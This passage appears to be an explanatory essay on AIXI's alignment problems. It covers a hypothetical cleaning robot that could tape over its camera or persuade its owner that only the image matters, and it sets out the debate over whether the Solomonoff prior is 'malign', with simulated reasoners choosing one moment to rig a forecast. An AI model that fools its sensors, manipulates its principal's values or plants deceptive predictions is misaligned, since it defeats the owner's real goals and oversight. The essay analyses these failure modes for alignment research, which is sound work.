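The robot cleans the floor, even though it knows exactly how to fool the camera.

The rule that produced the 90 per cent figure contains the normative assumption. The robot can't learn this assumption by watching the owner, because the same behaviour fits many different goals. If the rule treats every spotless image as evidence that the owner values spotless images, the robot will still tape over the lens.

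The robot might also influence the evidence. Suppose it could persuade the owner to announce that only the image matters, and the rule then gave the second utility function a probability of nearly 1. Persuading the owner and taping up the photograph would be worth nearly 1, compared with 0.8 for cleaning. To prevent this, the designer has to decide which changes of mind count as learning about the owner's values and which count as tampering with them. Even a perfect predictor of what the owner would say after each conversation wouldn't settle which statements should count as evidence.

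In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that the agent infer a model of the world from its history and then calculate the utility of what is happening in that model. If the robot tapes a photograph over the lens, its model contains a photograph, a covered lens and a dirty floor. The utility depends on the floor, so the photograph does not increase it.

The designer has to describe the floor before the robot has learned its model, and the description then has to match something in that model. Hibbard acknowledges that such descriptions are assumptions about the environment, so the method won't work in every environment.

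Solomonoff's way of weighing programs makes the match harder. As with the Sun-centred and Earth-centred programs, one program might simulate a floor and calculate the image from it, while another produces the same images without representing a floor. Observations couldn't determine which program the utility should apply to. Choosing a program that simulates floors requires an assumption about how to interpret a model, separate from the normative assumption involved in caring about the floor.

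In a comment on *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth writes that choosing a utility function that matches human values is roughly the whole problem of aligning AI. Wyeth thinks AIXI partly separates that problem from prediction but doesn't solve it.

### Reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior might itself be "malign", meaning that reasoners with their own aims could bias its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail:

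1. M penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can have a high weight.
2. In some of these universes, life evolves, and some of it becomes intelligent and has aims.
3. These beings work out that people elsewhere might use M to make important decisions, and that what happens in their own universe affects M's forecasts.
4. They simulate those people's worlds and arrange for part of their own universe, which the program prints as its output, to match the people's observations. Their program then gains weight as the observations come in.
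5. When an important decision arrives, they change the output so that M's forecast favours the choice they want.

Such a program could be short enough to matter. The Game of Life is a simple grid of cells whose patterns can become very complex. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes could specify it, together with a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading its output, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. The observations that precede an important decision probably contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits them is long anyway. The roundabout program only has to be shorter than the straightforward one, which must specify our universe and then find one particular camera in it.

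The simulated beings can also concentrate their effort. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, those whose version of M favours them, and about only one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest would increase their weight in the cases they care about by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits. The conclusion is sensitive to these guesses, because every 10 bits changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of about a thousand.

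M's error bounds allow this. Suppose that just before a decision, the malign program has 1,000 times the weight of an honest one. M then gives the malign forecast a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the forecast fails, the malign program drops out and M loses about 10 bits, which is negligible over a long record. But by then someone has already acted on the forecast. A commenter on Wyeth's later essay about the argument makes the same point, that reasoners who predict well nearly all the time can choose when to make their one false prediction.

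### Would the reasoners succeed?

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malign doesn't have to be longer than one that stays honest, because it needs no instruction to turn. It only simulates a universe, and the beings in that universe decide for themselves when to interfere.

A harder objection is that the beings can't see their program's output. They don't know which part of their universe the program prints, and for every program that prints a 1 in a given situation, an equally short one prints a 0. Christiano expects them to work out the simplest ways of reading data from their universe and use several at once. But if they can't tell whether the 1s and 0s in a signal will be swapped, they may not know how to shift a forecast the way they want.

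Their simulations also need vast computing resources. M doesn't penalise long running times, but beings who use these resources to influence strangers can't use them for anything else. Xu replies that some universes may have computing power to spare. Groups with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential groups could each interfere with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each would occasionally get its way.

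In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the beings must understand someone's predictor well enough to control it, using less computing power than that person needs to run it. One reply is that such gaps are common because some ways of solving a problem are far more efficient than others. But gaps common among ordinary algorithms might not exist for M, which no computer can run.

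*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes how conversations at a conference persuaded Wyeth to stop rejecting the argument. Wyeth's earlier objection was that if M gives serious weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, perhaps we should too, in which case nobody is attacking the prior. But we know that any predictor of our universe is part of it and runs on a physical machine. M doesn't start with this assumption, so it needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor and not from the inside of a star. Beings who simulate only decision-makers don't have to specify much of that information.

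The argument therefore depends partly on the same fault as the anvil problem. Wyeth now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that M is not malign in practice. As important moments pass without interference, M should gradually stop expecting any, although this could take many years. The computer scientist Wei Dai had objected that the simulators could keep starting new simulations that matched everything observed so far, so the passing of time would not be evidence against them. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten contributions to the debate from 2018 to 2025, the latest by Wyeth. Nobody has proved whether the universal prior is malign.

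This criticism involves both beliefs and goals. The fault would lie in AIXI's beliefs, and a better goal wouldn't remove it, because an agent that only wanted clean floors would get the same rigged forecasts. But the simulated beings' goals would determine the direction of the error, and its timing would depend on which decisions matter to them. More data might not help, since the malign program and the correct one make the same predictions until the moment of the decision. A designer would have to change the prior in advance, for example by penalising slow programs or by assuming that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. Either change needs a reason why one ought to start from the new prior, and that reason can't come from M.
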